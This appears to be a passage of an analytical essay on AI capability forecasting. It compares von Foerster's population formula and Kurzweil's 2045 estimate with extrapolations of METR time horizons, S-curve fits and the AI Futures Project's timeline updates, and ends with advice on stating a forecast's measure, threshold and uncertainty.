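In the formula, the population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people were alive then. The table compares the formula with United Nations mid-year estimates.

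| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For more than 30 years the forecast looked too cautious because the population was larger than the formula predicted. The population fell below the curve only in the mid-1990s. But its growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula implied a rise to 2.7% by 1990 and 6% by 2010. Anyone who watched the growth rate could have foreseen the failure in the 1970s, two decades before it showed in the total.

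The formula was bound to fail by 2026, because it has the population doubling between mid-February and the end of June that year, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date an uncertainty of 5.5 years. That margin covered the scatter of the estimates around the curve, assuming population kept following it. The much larger risk was that people would start having fewer children, which no statistical fit to the earlier data could have quantified.

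### Kurzweil's 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 by comparing projected computing power with that of all human brains. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2020 and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines will perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains.

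Going from 10^16 to 10^26 in 25 years takes 33 doublings of nine months each. The next table holds that pace and the trillion dollars a year fixed, and varies only how far the new machines must exceed all human brains.

| New machines compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| equal | 2022 |
| a thousand times | 2030 |
| a million times | 2037 |
| a billion times | 2045 |
| a trillion times | 2052 |

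The choice of a billion therefore accounts for more than 20 years of the forecast. Kurzweil expected new computing to roughly match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he rejected this lower threshold because the change would not yet be profound enough. He gives no reason for choosing a billion over a million. A thousandfold error in his estimate of the brain would also shift the date by seven or eight years.

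The date of 2045 also relies on the doubling time continuing to shrink. The smooth curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century had computing per dollar doubling every 1.2 years by 2000, and at a steady 1.2 years, 33 doublings after 2020 would end in 2060. His starting value of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020 was too high at standard precision. A $699 Nvidia graphics card performed about 3 × 10^13 such calculations per second that year, which leaves $1,000 about eight doublings short. Counting the less precise calculations that AI systems use narrows the gap. None of these figures shows how calculations per second translate into intelligence, which Kurzweil's threshold is supposed to measure.

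### Whether time horizons will level off

The projections for the work month and the work year assumed that horizons keep growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose that horizons may soon level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. On their curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed after that. The curve typically differed from a model's estimated horizon by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

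Much of that advantage comes from the scale they used to measure errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 20% miss is 36 minutes for a model with a three-hour horizon and less than one minute for a model with a four-minute horizon. Their curve therefore had to fit the newest models closely, while the oldest had almost no effect on it. On a logarithmic scale, both misses count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison of the two fits is unfair.

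New data soon contradicted the simple S-curve. Such a curve grows fastest at half its ceiling. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (July), so the curve's ceiling must have been between three and four hours. Two weeks after the preprint appeared, METR added Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

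Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies the capability of the base model by the gain from reasoning and gives each its own S-curve. The base curve began to slow in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning curve was projected to slow from June 2026. Combined, they stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying a series of S-curves can keep overall growth going until the last of them levels off. Continued growth then depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which cannot be predicted from the curves. They consider both this model and continued exponential growth plausible. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though only a few months of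 data bear on it.

METR says it does not fit a logistic curve because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The arithmetic supports this. A logistic curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it began as, while the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the central estimate to more than five times it. This is a good reason not to publish an estimated ceiling, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

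A ceiling can also be too far away to matter. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, x / (K − x), the present level divided by the remaining distance to the ceiling, doubles at regular intervals. Suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and at first doubles every 131 days. A ceiling of 4,000 hours delays the date when the horizon reaches a work year by one doubling time, from September 2028 to February 2029. A ceiling of 2,100 hours delays it to April 2030, and with a ceiling of 1,900 hours the horizon never reaches a work year. At 12 hours, all three curves are within 1% of the exponential.

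### The jump to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about eight points above Opus 4.6 on the company's capability index. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, but this time it took two. One forecaster converted the gain into METR's units and got 2.9 doublings, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87. If horizons then kept doubling once a month, the forecaster calculated, AI models would complete tasks that take a person more than five years by the end of 2026, and tasks that take 300 years by mid-2027.

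The forecaster labelled this a hypothetical and considered it unlikely but not impossible. The projection's weakest part is the doubling time, which rests largely on the gap between two announcements. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the measured pace would have been half as fast. The estimated acceleration also depends on where the bend in the trend is placed. Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before if the bend is at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it is at Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back within a point or so of the older trend. But it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it could not show what the frontier would do next.

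METR could not check the figure of 87 hours, because its tasks at the time gave unreliable results above 16 hours. But Naam reports a later conversion of Epoch's index into METR's units, which put the frontier's 80% success horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for Opus 4.6, hypothetical monthly doubling would have given about 250 hours by then, and the ordinary trend of doubling every 131 days from February would have given 3.6 hours. By this conversion, monthly doubling was about nine times too high and the ordinary trend about seven times too low. The conversion is an extrapolation, however, and Naam notes that its result is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal research work, which would put the internal figure at about 12 minutes.

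### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group later used METR's time horizons in a model to forecast an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's lead writers, moved his median date for this system from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a shorter doubling time and partly because the threshold changed from a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon. By the formula, dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about seven months at 131 days each.

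Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this reliance on time horizons a huge weakness. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upwards. Their update added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. For the second, they extrapolate uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI is no help. A rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 is an increase of a third, but it doubles uplift minus 1.

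In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

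| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Speed-up of research per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report in their own work | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

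None of the first four methods uses time horizons, and the last uses them at most in how the group built its model. The dates agree well, but most of the methods rely on the past year at Anthropic, so they share much of their evidence. The full model gives later dates when the group requires it to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

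Cotra explains why doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Part of that progress comes from growth in computing power, which AI has not sped up, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speedup in algorithms is only the square root of the gain in labour productivity, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she arrives at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The agreement is encouraging, but each step relies on a simple model, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

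The group's record so far is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they thought 75% was closer. The median over individual predictions was 84%, but they preferred to average over categories of prediction. In November they judged AI's contribution to research to be five months ahead of the scenario. AI could be behind schedule on the quantitative measures and ahead in its contribution to research, so whether *AI 2027* is on track depends on what one counts. Naam, using OpenAI's internal work, finds that the scenario's task horizons are 111 times too long.

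A date for full automation also leaves open what happens afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the METR report persuaded him that AI will automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. It changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back later. A doubled pace of progress rules out only the strongest versions of that bottleneck.

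### What to report with a date

If a forecaster writes only that AI will do a year's work by September 2028, readers can't judge the claim. A complete version would be that, by September 2028, an AI model will complete half of well-specified software tasks that take an expert 2,000 hours, assuming the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and keeps doubling every 131 days. Each part of that forecast needs its own range.

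A forecast has to state its measure first, because changing the measure can move the projected date more than anything else. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found at 80% success between METR's scale and OpenAI's internal work also held at 50%, models would reach the threshold on such work five doublings later, in mid-2030. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible in METR's human times would move the date by about five months.

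The forecaster also has to choose a scale. Extrapolating the logarithm of the horizon gives a date when the horizon will reach one work year. The share of METR's tasks that models complete can't be extrapolated to that date, because it can't exceed 100% and the longest of METR's original tasks take about 30 hours. A forecaster should say which quantity they expect to keep growing steadily, and why.

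The starting value and the doubling time both have published intervals. Combining the most favourable ends gives July 2027 for the work year, and combining the least favourable ends gives November 2029. This range assumes exponential growth and, like von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years, leaves out the possibility that growth follows another curve. The forecaster can give separate dates for a curve whose doubling time shrinks and for one with a ceiling, with a rough probability for each, and should tell readers that these probabilities are judgments.

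Forecasters should explain why they chose a particular threshold. If they chose 2,000-hour tasks because these represent a whole research project, they should explain why a model with an 80-hour horizon and a good manager would not be enough, and what result would show that a model had reached the threshold.

A forecast is more useful if people can check it before the date arrives. In February 2027, the horizon should reach 83 hours on the 131-day trend, or 43 hours on the 197-day trend. Testing this will require enough tasks of that length with reliable data on how long they take humans, which METR did not have when it measured Opus 4.6.
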